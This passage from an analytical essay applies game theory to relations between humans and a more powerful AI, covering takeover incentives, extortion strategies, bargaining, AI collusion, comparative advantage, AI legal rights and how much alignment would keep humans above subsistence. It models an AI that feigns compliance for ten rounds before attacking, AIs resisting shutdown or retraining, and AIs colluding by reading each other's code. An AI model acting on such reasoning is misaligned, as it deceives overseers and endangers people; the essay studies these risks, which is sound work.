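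Saklakov assumes that takeovers always succeed and that the AI earns as much afterwards as before. Suppose instead that a takeover succeeds with some probability, that the AI gets nothing if it fails, and that if it succeeds the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it did with human help. With β = 0.99, p = 1 percent and no other costs, the AI takes over only if the success probability times θ is above about 0.51. An AI with an 80 percent chance of success and 60 percent of its output afterwards would comply, because the product is 0.48. But an AI that no longer had to share anything with humans might earn more after a takeover, which would make confrontation more attractive than the model implies.

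Whether the AI complies also depends on the fixed risk of shutdown. If a takeover costs 10 and β is 0.99, the AI complies as long as the risk is below about one in 800 per round. If humans could convince it that they would shut it down only for breaking the rules, a compliant AI would face no risk and would never gain from a takeover in this model. But humans might become frightened and shut it down anyway, so they have a commitment problem too.

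In Saklakov's model, the AI either tries to take over immediately or never does, because its chances of success don't improve with time. In a footnote, Saklakov concedes that growing capability would complicate this. Suppose β is 0.99, p is 1 percent, and a takeover takes no resources but has a 30 percent chance of success now and a 90 percent chance in ten rounds. Attacking now is worth about 30 to the AI, complying forever about 50, and complying for ten rounds before attacking about 82. The AI therefore does best of the three by waiting, and for those ten rounds it behaves exactly like one that intends to comply forever.

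## What decides how far above the minimum humans end up?

In the Work/Share game, patient players can sustain almost any payoff for the human between 1 and 4.33, and the folk theorem doesn't predict which. That depends on which equilibrium the players reach, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes this problem as understudied, because most AI research is about finding any equilibrium rather than a good one. It also reports that standard learning algorithms in repeated games tend to end up in mutual defection, which here means Withhold/Take.

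Two players who are willing to cooperate can also fail because they follow different plans. Suppose the human adopts the grim trigger and expects an even split, while the AI follows the lottery deal, in which it shares 40 percent of the time. Each plan is part of an equilibrium. But the first time the AI takes under the lottery, probably in round one, the human treats it as cheating and withholds forever. Both then get 1. So even a much stronger AI has a reason to agree on one plan with the human, but that doesn't settle whose plan they will follow.

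### Bargaining power and patience

If the two sides negotiate with unequal bargaining power, economists use a version of Nash's solution that weights each side's gain over the disagreement point. The players then maximise

(h − d_H)^(1−p) × (a − d_A)^p.

Here h and a are the payoffs of the human and the AI, d_H and d_A are what they get if bargaining fails, and p is the AI's bargaining power, between 0 and 1.

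In the Work/Share game, d_H and d_A are both 1. For any p from 0.4 to 0.6, the payoffs are split evenly, because each extra point for the AI would take 1.5 points from the human, and a slight advantage in power isn't enough to justify that. Above p = 0.6, the human gets 6 − 5p, which is 2 at p = 0.8, 1.5 at p = 0.9, and approaches the floor of 1 as p approaches 1.

The formula takes p as given. Mohseni uses p to represent advantages that the disagreement payoffs leave out, such as patience, commitment and speed of action. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein showed how patience alone can determine p. In his model, two players divide a pot of 1. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer a round later. They continue alternating offers until they agree.

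Let the human's β be 0.9 and the AI's 0.99. Write x for the share the AI keeps when it proposes and y for the share the human keeps when it proposes. The human will accept anything worth at least y a round later, which is 0.9y now, so the AI offers exactly that. The AI will accept 0.99x for the same reason. This gives two equations:

1 − x = 0.9y and 1 − y = 0.99x.

Solving them gives x = (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.92. If the AI makes the first offer, it takes 92 percent of the pot and the human accepts 8 percent immediately. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in Rubinstein's model, whereas the folk theorem allows a range of outcomes.

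Going first matters very little here. Even if the human opens, it gets only 9 percent. If both players had a β of 0.99, whoever opened would get 50.3 percent. As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches Nash's solution with a p of about 0.91, which would leave the human with about 1.4 in the Work/Share game.

An AI doesn't age or need to eat while it waits, but it may not be the more patient side, because its developer may replace it. A 10 percent chance of replacement each round would lower its effective β from 0.99 to about 0.89, and it would then get only about half the pot, even if it made the first offer. This assumes that the AI cares about being replaced. If it expected its successor to pursue the same goals, it could wait as long as before. People can also make themselves more patient, as a union does when it builds up a strike fund.

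### Extortion

An AI could also secure a large share without negotiating. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) studied players who care about their long-run average payoff in a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as in the Work/Share game. They found strategies that let one player fix the ratio between the two players' gains, whatever the other player does.

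Suppose the AI wants its gain over 1 to be three times the human's, a ratio Press and Dyson call the extortion factor. After each round, the AI subtracts three times the human's gain from its own and divides the result by 26. If it has just shared, it then adds 1. The final number is the probability that it shares in the next round.

| What happened last round | AI's gain minus three times the human's | Chance that the AI shares next |
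|---|---|---|
| Human works, AI shares | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Human withholds, AI shares | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Human works, AI takes | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Human withholds, AI takes | 0 | 0 |

This works because, in a long game, the AI shares in the same proportion of rounds whether one counts from the first round or the second. The adjustments therefore average to zero, and so do the numbers in the middle column. This makes the AI's average gain three times the human's.

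The human still does best by always working. The AI then shares in 7 of every 11 rounds, so the human averages about 1.91 and the AI about 3.73. With an extortion factor of 10, the averages are 1.31 and 4.13. As the factor grows, the human's payoff approaches 1, its minmax value, and the AI's approaches 4.33, the most that any equilibrium could give it. The AI has to leave the human slightly more than 1, because at exactly 1 the human gains nothing by working.

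A human who gradually shifts towards whatever gives a higher payoff will end up working all the time. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extortion factor of 5, using ten ways of adjusting. In every run, the extorter ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 and its partner with 1.59. Having a longer memory also doesn't help the partner.

### Refusing to be extorted

A human who understands the strategy can refuse to work. Both sides then get 1 a round, which is 0.91 less for the human and 2.73 less for the AI. Press and Dyson describe this as an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

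If the human's discount factor β is 0.95 and refusing will eventually bring an even split, the human gains by holding out for up to 15 rounds. Against an extortion factor of 10, it gains by holding out for up to 36, because it gives up less by refusing. But refusing works only if the AI is watching and can change its strategy, not if it has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch".

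Humans could use a fixed strategy too. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies. If a player sticks to one, an extorter earns less the more it demands, so its best reply is to lower the extortion factor to 1. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studies one found by a machine-learning search. These strategies help only against an AI that adjusts its demands to increase its own payoff.

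In the Work/Share game, each player can set the other's long-run average score anywhere from 1 to 3, but not its own. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion of the paper, Press proposes a treaty in which each player sets the other's score to 3 and lowers it for a while if its own score drops, so neither gains by cheating. But the treaty only works if the human can hold the AI to a low score, and once the AI can seize everything for a payoff of v, the human can't push its score below v.

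In experiments, people do refuse to go along with extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program without telling them what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate and others generous, meaning that they let the student do at least as well as the program. Students would have earned the most by cooperating every round, whichever program they faced, but they cooperated 68 percent of the time with the generous programs and only 34 percent with the extortionate ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played but less than the generous programs, about €0.19 to €0.21 a round compared with €0.24.

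I would not lean on this result too heavily, and other experiments show why.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite. Extortion also tends to work when people know they face an institution with a fixed strategy, and an AI system running the same program for everyone would look much like that. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that players who could win a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner didn't become more cooperative when the partner punished them. Refusing to cooperate gives an AI a reason to relent only if it wants a high payoff for itself, not if it wants to beat the human.

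Extortion also lasts only if the human would stop working in response to worse treatment. If the human always worked, the AI would do better to take every time. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down elsewhere.

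The mathematician Karl Sigmund and the biologist Martin Nowak pointed out in the discussion with Press that, within a single population, successful extorters multiply until they mostly meet each other, and then neither gains anything. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) found that evolving populations favour generous strategies. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. Humans and AIs don't form a single population either, so an AI that extorted humans wouldn't necessarily have to face its own strategy.

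### Who can commit first?

An extorter that makes a demand and then becomes unavailable to bargain has committed to that demand. Economists call a player who commits before the other chooses a Stackelberg leader. Leading is an advantage in a game like this one because the follower can only choose its best response to the leader's commitment.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that a patient player may not need a real commitment if it faces a series of short-lived opponents. Suppose an AI meets a new person each round, with 10 units to divide. The person can accept 1 unit and leave the AI 9, or insist on half. If the person insists, the AI can give in, so that each gets 5, or refuse, so that both get nothing. If there were only one round and the person knew that the AI cared only about its own payoff, the person would insist, because the AI would give in.

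Now suppose people think there is a 1 percent chance that the AI's design makes it refuse every time, and they can see how earlier cases ended. Accepting brings 1 unit, while insisting brings 5 if the AI gives in and nothing if it refuses, so a person insists only if they think the chance of refusal is below 80 percent. Each time the AI refuses such a person, the next person's estimate that it always refuses rises, by Bayes' rule, to at least 1.25 times its previous value. Starting from 1 percent, the estimate passes 80 percent after at most 20 such refusals, and from then on everyone accepts 1 unit.

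An AI that always refuses therefore averages at least 9β²⁰, which is about 7.4 when β is 0.99 and 8.8 when it is 0.999. An ordinary selfish AI can get as much by always refusing too. Fudenberg and Levine showed more generally that in every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player gets nearly what it could get by publicly committing to its best fixed action, as long as its opponents think such a commitment is possible.

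The people in this example lose because none of them benefits from holding out for the next person's sake. A lasting human institution that dealt with the AI on everyone's behalf would benefit from holding out, and it could build its own reputation. Abreu and Pearce studied the case in which both players last and either might be stubborn. Each can then get nearly its share under Nash's solution with threats by demanding exactly that share and carrying out its threat until the other side gives in. This rules out most of the payoffs the folk theorem allows, but an AI with better threats still gets more.

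If both sides can commit, they may race to do it. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. In Clifton's version, a driver who gives way loses 1. If both throw out the wheel at once, they crash and each loses 10.

AI could change this race, because an AI may be able to rewrite itself or let others inspect how it works, which a human negotiator can't do. Either ability would make its commitments easier to believe. This transparency may or may not make matters safer. Close monitoring would let each side notice the other preparing a dangerous commitment, but it would also give each side more reason to make one, since there is little point in a commitment the other side can't see.

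### Competition among humans

The analysis so far assumes one human party and one AI. In that case, even an AI with nearly all the bargaining power has to leave humans 0.221, the payoff that kept them contributing in the earlier example from Mohseni's model, or their breakdown payoff if that is larger. The breakdown payoff is larger if humans would lose less than about 65 percent of their pre-AI payoff in a breakdown. If they would lose half, for instance, the AI would have to leave them 0.316.

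Human suppliers can lose even this limited protection if they compete. Mohseni considers several identical groups, any of which could supply what the AI needs. Each group states the payoff it wants, and the AI deals with the one that asks for the least. If the winning group asked for more than its breakdown payoff, a rival could ask for slightly less and win. So every group ends up with its breakdown payoff, however much the AI depends on what they supply. If three groups instead had different breakdown payoffs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the winner could get at most 0.2.

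Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found something similar among students. One student played a prisoner's dilemma with two others at the same time. In some groups, this student could also replace one partner with a student waiting outside, once every ten rounds. Of the 29 students with that option, 13 became extorters, compared with 1 of the 17 without it. The extorters earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, while in groups without an extorter both sides earned 22.1. The extorters soon replaced the few partners who resisted.

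Sixteen of the 29 powerful students didn't extort anyone. But students may care about fairness towards each other, so their restraint is not a good reason to expect the same from an AI with no such concern.

Humans keep their leverage if they jointly control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. Mohseni argues that control of computing therefore affects who benefits as well as safety, because only the people who control the supply have the leverage. Everyone else depends on how that group treats them.

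### Competition among AIs

Rival AIs could bid for human cooperation, which would raise humans' share. Mohseni supposes that humans can work with only one of them. Each AI keeps raising its bid until winning is worth no more to it than losing. This happens when humans get 1 − θ of all resources, the most a selfish AI with independence θ would give up.

Competition then gives humans everything that their cooperation adds, but it can't make the AIs need more of their help. If resources are five times as productive in human hands as before the AI, humans' payoff is 0.918 at θ = 0.5 but only 0.393 at θ = 0.9, well below the pre-AI baseline.

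The AIs also have to actually compete in the bidding. Copies of one model, or several AIs under one developer, might bargain as a single party. Independent AIs could also collude, including in ways humans can't. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program for the one-round prisoner's dilemma that reads the other player's code and cooperates only if it matches its own. A less fragile version cooperates with 1 percent probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different one. If AIs used such methods to keep their bids low, humans would get less.

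Colluding over many rounds is also easier for a small group. Suppose n bidders take turns winning on favourable terms. On average each gets 1/n of the total gain per round. By undercutting the others, a bidder could take the whole gain once, after which competition would wipe it out. Keeping to the agreement is better if 1/n is at least 1 − β, so

β ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three AI developers need a β of only about 0.67 to sustain a cartel, while a thousand groups of human workers holding out for a better price need 0.999. This comparison leaves out laws, unions and strike funds, which can punish undercutting in other ways, but it suggests that an AI cartel would be easier to hold together than a human one unless people organise into a few large blocs.

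### What could favour an even split?

Bargaining power and focal points can both guide people to one outcome among many. A focal point is an answer that stands out to everyone, and Thomas Schelling argued that people often settle on one. When Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered people money for naming the same English city as an anonymous partner, most chose London. In the Work/Share game, 3 each stands out in the same way. An AI that learned from human writing might recognise it too, and once both sides expect an even split, a player who demands more risks a breakdown.

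Fairness conventions can also raise what humans get, because people will accept a loss to punish those who break them. In the 2014 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, a student who cooperated 10 percent less with the most extortionate computer program lost about €0.011 a round and reduced the program's earnings by €0.029. An AI that expects people to reject unfair terms has a selfish reason to offer better ones, even if it has no sense of fairness. This reason weakens as the AI becomes more independent of humans, because it then loses less when they refuse.

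An even split also becomes harder to define, because a human payoff between 0 and 1 and an AI's output in the thousands have no common unit. People might propose equal shares of resources, equal gains from the deal, or only that nobody should end up worse off than before.

Mohseni compared three rules for dividing the gains across 512 combinations of the model's parameters, assuming equal bargaining power and an AI that doesn't care about humans. Nash's rule left both sides better off than they would be without each other in 36 percent of cases. A rule that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain did so in 39 percent, and one that gives both the same absolute gain did so in 59 percent. The 59 percent figure depends on the units used to measure gains, so it doesn't show that the rule is better for humans.

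None of these rules can give humans more than a selfish AI would accept. For example, once the AI can get 4 by seizing everything, it would no longer accept 3 each, and a convention of splitting evenly could at most raise the human's payoff from just above 0.1 towards 1.5.

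## Can trade, law or the AI's own values keep humans above the minimum?

People who expect humans to do well alongside a much more powerful AI usually point to trade, law, or the AI caring about humans. Any of these could leave humans far above their minmax value, but each depends on conditions that may not last as AI becomes more capable.

### Why an AI might buy work it can do better itself

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. For example, an AI might be better than a person at both designing medicines and repairing the machines it runs on, and the two could still gain by trading.

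| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI (an hour of computing)** | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| **Person (an hour of work)** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 5 designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI gives the person 3 designs for a repair, both come out 2 designs ahead.

Now suppose the AI improves and can produce 100 designs or 4 repairs in an hour. It gives up 25 designs for each repair it makes, so it would gain by trading fewer than 25 designs for a repair. The person is no better at repairs than before, but could get several times as much for an hour of work.

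Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this to a future in which AI outperforms people at every task. Because computing is limited, AI will be used where it is most valuable, which may leave well-paid work for people in other tasks. Smith calls this possible, "perhaps even likely" (quoted in IC2 Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?*). When he reposted the article two years later, he complained that readers had taken it as a prediction that such jobs would definitely exist.

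*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article in the Virginia Law Review, gives the example of an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human. But there are infinitely many primes, so any computing time it spent on maintenance would be time it could have used to find more of them. It would rather give people something, perhaps a vaccine formula, in exchange for doing the maintenance. On this argument, an AI could be arbitrarily intelligent and still want to trade.

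### What happens to wages when computing is cheap

The most an AI will pay for a repair is what it would cost to do the repair itself, which is the computing time the repair takes multiplied by the value of that time. In the example, a quarter of an hour at 100 designs an hour comes to 25 designs. As AI improves, the repair takes less computing time, but each hour of computing may become more valuable. Smith's argument holds only if the rise in value makes up for the fall in time.

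Computing stays valuable only while it is scarce. If people can keep building chips and data centres, they will do so until an extra hour of computing is worth no more than it costs to supply. According to Mohseni, two economics papers, Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) and Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), find that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. This is compatible with comparative advantage, since people can still sell their work, but the cost of computing sets the price.

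Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor, because AI would also make many goods cheaper. If wages fell by 90 percent and prices fell by 95 percent, people could buy twice as much. But goods that the AI also needs might not get cheaper.

Smith makes an exception for this case, when energy can be turned into more computing. Suppose a person does 8 repairs a day and needs 50 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and transport. If the AI would use 10 kilowatt-hours on each repair, it would give up to 80 kilowatt-hours a day for the work, enough for the person to live on. Once it can do a repair with 1 kilowatt-hour, it will give at most 8, which is too little. An AI that had plenty of energy and lacked only chips would still give 50, because people don't need advanced chips to live and their work would free some chips for other uses.

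So a lot depends on what the AI runs short of first. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They also suggest that a more capable AI might build fusion reactors, after which chips would again be the limit. That is possible, but the AI could use the new energy to make more chips, and energy might then run short again.

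Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep working for each other, since AI that was busy with more valuable work would be too expensive for most jobs. But people who trade only with each other still need land and energy, and AIs could outbid them for both. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage is consistent with mass displacement, collapsing wages and most of the gains going to the owners of capital.

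### Horses and sunlight

When tractors replaced draught horses, the land that had grown their feed could be used to grow something else. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the automobile. It also notes that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. Mohseni adds an example from biology. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, which nearly all complex cells depend on, after it acquired another way to perform the same function.

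Unlike horses, people own things. A horse couldn't buy a field and grow its own oats, but people who own land or power stations would get richer if AIs bid for those assets. This helps only people who own something, and only while the AI respects their ownership.

The argument from comparative advantage assumes that each side keeps what it started with, whether or not they trade. An AI strong enough to take what people have would compare trading with taking, rather than with not trading. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects more generally that Smith's argument relies on simplifying assumptions that break down once AI is very strong.

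Mohseni also cites a 2024 essay that makes this objection, *The sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth's share alone. But an AI that wanted as much energy as possible, and got nothing in return for the sunlight, would still prefer to have it. The small size of the loss matters only if the AI has some reason to spare people, such as care for them or fear of what they could do.

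### Rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose using law to make trade more attractive than taking. They start from the situation under current law, which they call the state of nature. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company can switch it off or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to do either, and the AI has a reason to resist.

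| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore the AI** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

These are the payoffs of the Work/Share game multiplied by a thousand. But here an attacker aims to disempower the other side permanently, so there may be no next round in which to punish it, and repetition can't sustain peace as it did in the Work/Share game. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help either, since it already expects humans to switch it off.

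Humans could give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer. If humans exploit an AI that obeys them, the AI gets 1,500 instead of 0 and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if exploiting an obedient AI were worth 3,999 in total instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. Humans would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI, which would leave it with less than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans could also withdraw the protections whenever they liked, and the AI would know it.

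Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Their example is a sale in which the buyer may or may not pay and the seller may or may not deliver. Without enforceable contracts, the payoffs are exactly those of the Work/Share game, and in a single round neither side performs. With a court, anyone who cheats has to pay damages and legal costs:

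| | Seller delivers | Seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

With the court, performing is the better choice whatever the other side does, even for a player who gives no weight to future payoffs. A party that performs gets at least 2 even if the other cheats, so the court also raises each side's minmax value from 1 to 2, which no bargaining convention could do in this small game.

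A court can't enforce a contract not to attack, because if the AI disempowers humanity, there will be no court left to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it. Courts can enforce many small trades, though, and Salib and Goldstein argue that together these trades create a reason to keep the peace.

### How much trade outweighs an attack?

Each side gains 3 from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring, and the total keeps growing. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more rounds are needed.

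Repeated trade deters an attack only if the AI is extremely patient. With a discount factor of β, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − β) to the AI, which exceeds the 5,000 it would get by attacking only if β is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, the total passes 5,000 after about 3,600 rounds. At 0.99, it never gets above 300, so the AI does better by attacking. The same is true of a perfectly patient AI if there is more than a 1-in-1,667 chance after each trade that humans will shut it down.

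The patience this requires depends on how often they trade. If they trade daily, a β of 0.9994 means giving a payoff a year away about 80 percent of the weight of one today. If they trade monthly, it means about 99 percent. The payoffs are only illustrative, as Salib and Goldstein say, but the AI will always have to weigh a large prize now against small gains later. The prize may also grow as people gain more from trade, because they will have more to take.

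Even when trade is worth more than an attack, it isn't the only equilibrium. If each side expects the other to attack, both will. Let T be what the AI expects from trading indefinitely. Trading is its better choice only if it thinks the chance that humans will trade too is at least

1,000/(T − 4,000).

If T is 5,001, the AI has to be 99.9 percent sure that humans will cooperate. At 6,000 it has to be 50 percent sure, and at 14,000 only 10 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans would give up some profit by not exploiting AIs they could easily control, which would make their intention to cooperate more believable.

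The article's appendix works through a three-round version. Attacking brings 10 if the other side doesn't attack, and 2 each if both do. When both honour a contract, each gets 4 per round, so three rounds of trade bring each side 12. If neither honours it, each gets 1. If only one does, one side gets 3 and the other 2, though the text and the diagram disagree about which. Working backwards from the last round, Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides will cooperate throughout, and they call this the less risky of the two equilibria. With these numbers the two are equally risky, because trading beats attacking only if the AI thinks humans are more likely than not to trade.

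The calculation also treats 10 as the attacker's total, including anything it has already earned. An AI that trades twice and then attacks therefore finishes with 10, less than the 12 it would get by trading again. But an AI that has already used the computing time it earned keeps that benefit, worth 8 after two rounds, so attacking in the last round would bring its total to 18. Both sides would then attack in round three, and since they know this in advance, cooperation unravels back to round one. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation in their main model requires a game with no fixed end. The three-round version seems to sustain cooperation with a fixed end only because the attacker forfeits its past gains.

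Some evidence from human history suggests that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of states also associate more trade with less war. But in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could cheaply replace the other's work.

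### AIs that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein sort AIs into three groups by their power relative to humans. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, however much its goals differ from theirs. Salib and Goldstein put the AI systems of their time in this group. A moderate-power AI is roughly as capable as people, though it could be considerably weaker or stronger. It could do enormous harm, but it would risk a great deal by fighting humans. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity.

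Giving AIs rights makes a difference only with moderate-power AIs. Salib and Goldstein accept that a high-power AI may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. If the first AIs considered for rights are of this kind, they write, humans will die whether or not the AIs get rights.

Salib and Goldstein expect the moderate range to be wide, partly because of comparative advantage and partly because an AI would need to win with almost no losses. Humans who were about to lose could destroy what the AI wanted, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover, which would hurt the AI far more than it hurt people.

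They also consider the objection that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful and then attack. They reply that without rights war would start immediately, so rights at worst delay it, but they concede that the later war could be much worse, since humans might have won the earlier one. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would punish an AI for gaining power even if it hadn't yet harmed anyone. Humans would have to enforce these rules before the AI became too powerful for them to do so.

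### Living on property

Another legal proposal doesn't depend on human work having any value. According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that a law all parties accept matters most, and that under it humans could live on retirement income from what they own. If people kept 2 percent of an economy that grew a hundredfold, they would own twice as much as everyone together owned before the growth.

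The best reason for powerful AIs to respect the property of people they didn't need is that they might need the same law to deal with each other. An AI that helped take humans' property would weaken a system that protected its own, and would show the other AIs that it was willing to take what belonged to others.

Salib and Goldstein quote a relevant historical case, although they use it to make a different point. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't recover loans to people the Inquisition had imprisoned. The confiscations did damage trust in the law more widely, as the argument for shared law predicts. But they continued because the confiscators profited and others bore much of the loss. AIs might also find it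 easier than the Portuguese did to draw a clear line between a group they excluded and everyone else.

Salib and Goldstein want humans and AIs to pursue their different goals through voluntary bargains. A whole legal order could be built on this idea, with a rule that nobody may impose a dealing the other side hasn't accepted. If the AI couldn't break the rule, humans' minmax value would rise, from 0.1 to 1 in the game with attacks. A rule that only punished the AI after breaking it would leave that value unchanged, as the law did for Sona.

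A ban on force also wouldn't protect people from AIs that outbid them. Even if every sale of land and energy were voluntary, people with nothing to sell could become unable to afford food. Voluntary trade guarantees them only what they can get without property. Hanson's proposal therefore requires that nearly everyone own something, or that owners' income be shared with those who don't.

A law that protects humans needs an enforcer. If humans can enforce it against the AI, the AI isn't yet high-power. If they can't, the enforcer is more powerful than they are, and what humans get depends on its reasons for enforcing the law. Mohseni argues that this enforcer would be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Several AIs could enforce the law against one another with no single one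 in charge, but they would have to want it to cover humans. Some protection needs no enforcer. Good encryption can keep a message secret from a much more powerful party, but nothing comparable protects a field or a power station.

### How much would the AI have to care?

Some researchers conclude that the AI's values determine the outcome. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who argues that an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby.

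Mohseni's model puts a number on this, taking an AI that no longer needs humans and has nothing to fear from them. Its payoff is its own output weighted by 1 − α plus the human payoff weighted by α, where α is its alignment. If it leaves humans a share x of all resources, it loses κx of output, where κ is its capability. It will prefer this to keeping everything only if

α × (what humans gain) > (1 − α) × κx.

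To return to their pre-AI baseline, humans have to gain 0.632. Writing x_h for the share they need for that, α has to be more than

κx_h/(κx_h + 0.632).

Mohseni proves that this holds for any way of bargaining, since it requires only that both sides end up better off than they would be without each other. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement is stricter, because it then looks at the cost and benefit of the last bit of resources it gives up. If resources are five times as productive in human hands as before the AI, humans need a share of 0.2, and the two requirements come to:

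| AI's capability (κ) | Least α under any bargain | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An AI with an α of 0.9 gives people's payoff nine times the weight of its own output, so it cares about them a lot by ordinary standards. That is enough to keep humans above the minimum if the AI's capability is 10, but not if it is 100.

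In this model, such an AI leaves humans nothing if the decision is entirely its own and α is too low. At a capability of 100, it starts to give up resources only once α is above about 0.952. At 0.97 it leaves humans about a tenth of all resources, for a payoff of 0.38, and at 0.982, only 0.03 above the threshold, they are back to their baseline.

The exact figures depend on the units. If Mohseni had measured the AI's output in units a hundred times larger, a κ of 100 would have been a κ of 1, and 0.24 would have looked like enough. The requirement approaches 1 as capability grows whatever the units, but this conclusion depends on Mohseni's premise that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to what the unit is worth to humans.

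### Goals that can be satisfied

The AI may not always benefit from having more resources. Suppose it wants 100 units of output and has no use for more. If it could produce 1,000 units with all the resources, it needs only a tenth of them. It loses nothing by giving humans the rest, so even the slightest care for them would be enough to make it do so.

The requirement also stops rising if people become more productive as fast as the AI does. In the example, humans needed a fifth of resources when these were five times as productive for them. If the AI became a hundred times as capable and also made resources a hundred times as productive for humans, they would need only a five-hundredth. Leaving them that share would reduce the AI's output by 0.2 units, as it did at the start, so an α of just over 0.24 would still meet the minimum. But the amount of resources people need can shrink only so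 far, and an AI with an open-ended goal could use any amount.

Mohseni finds that even an AI with a satiable goal needs some alignment if people value being able to correct it, because correction threatens even a modest goal. Let c be the weight people give to control compared with consumption, and ρ the chance that they use full control to correct the AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power and would otherwise achieve its goal completely, its alignment α has to be at least ρ/(ρ + c). With c at 0.2, that is about 0.71 if the chance of correction is a half, and 0.83 if correction is certain. The AI therefore has to care more to accept more effective oversight. Unlike the earlier requirement, this one doesn't grow with the AI's capability.

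An AI may also care about the wrong thing. Training rewards what developers can measure, such as people's reported satisfaction, which may not track how well off they are. Mohseni shows that caring about an imperfect measure has the same effect as a lower α. If half of the measure reflects the real human payoff and the rest is fixed, an AI with an α of 0.9 bargains like one with an α of 0.82. If only a tenth does, it bargains like one with an α of 0.47, well short of the 0.76 that humans need at a capability of 10.

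The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate, with no goals of its own, and always do what its owners want. Mohseni replies that the second party in the model is then the people who control the AI, and α is how much they care about everyone else. Once they no longer need other people's work, α has to meet the same requirement.

### Competition can wear care away

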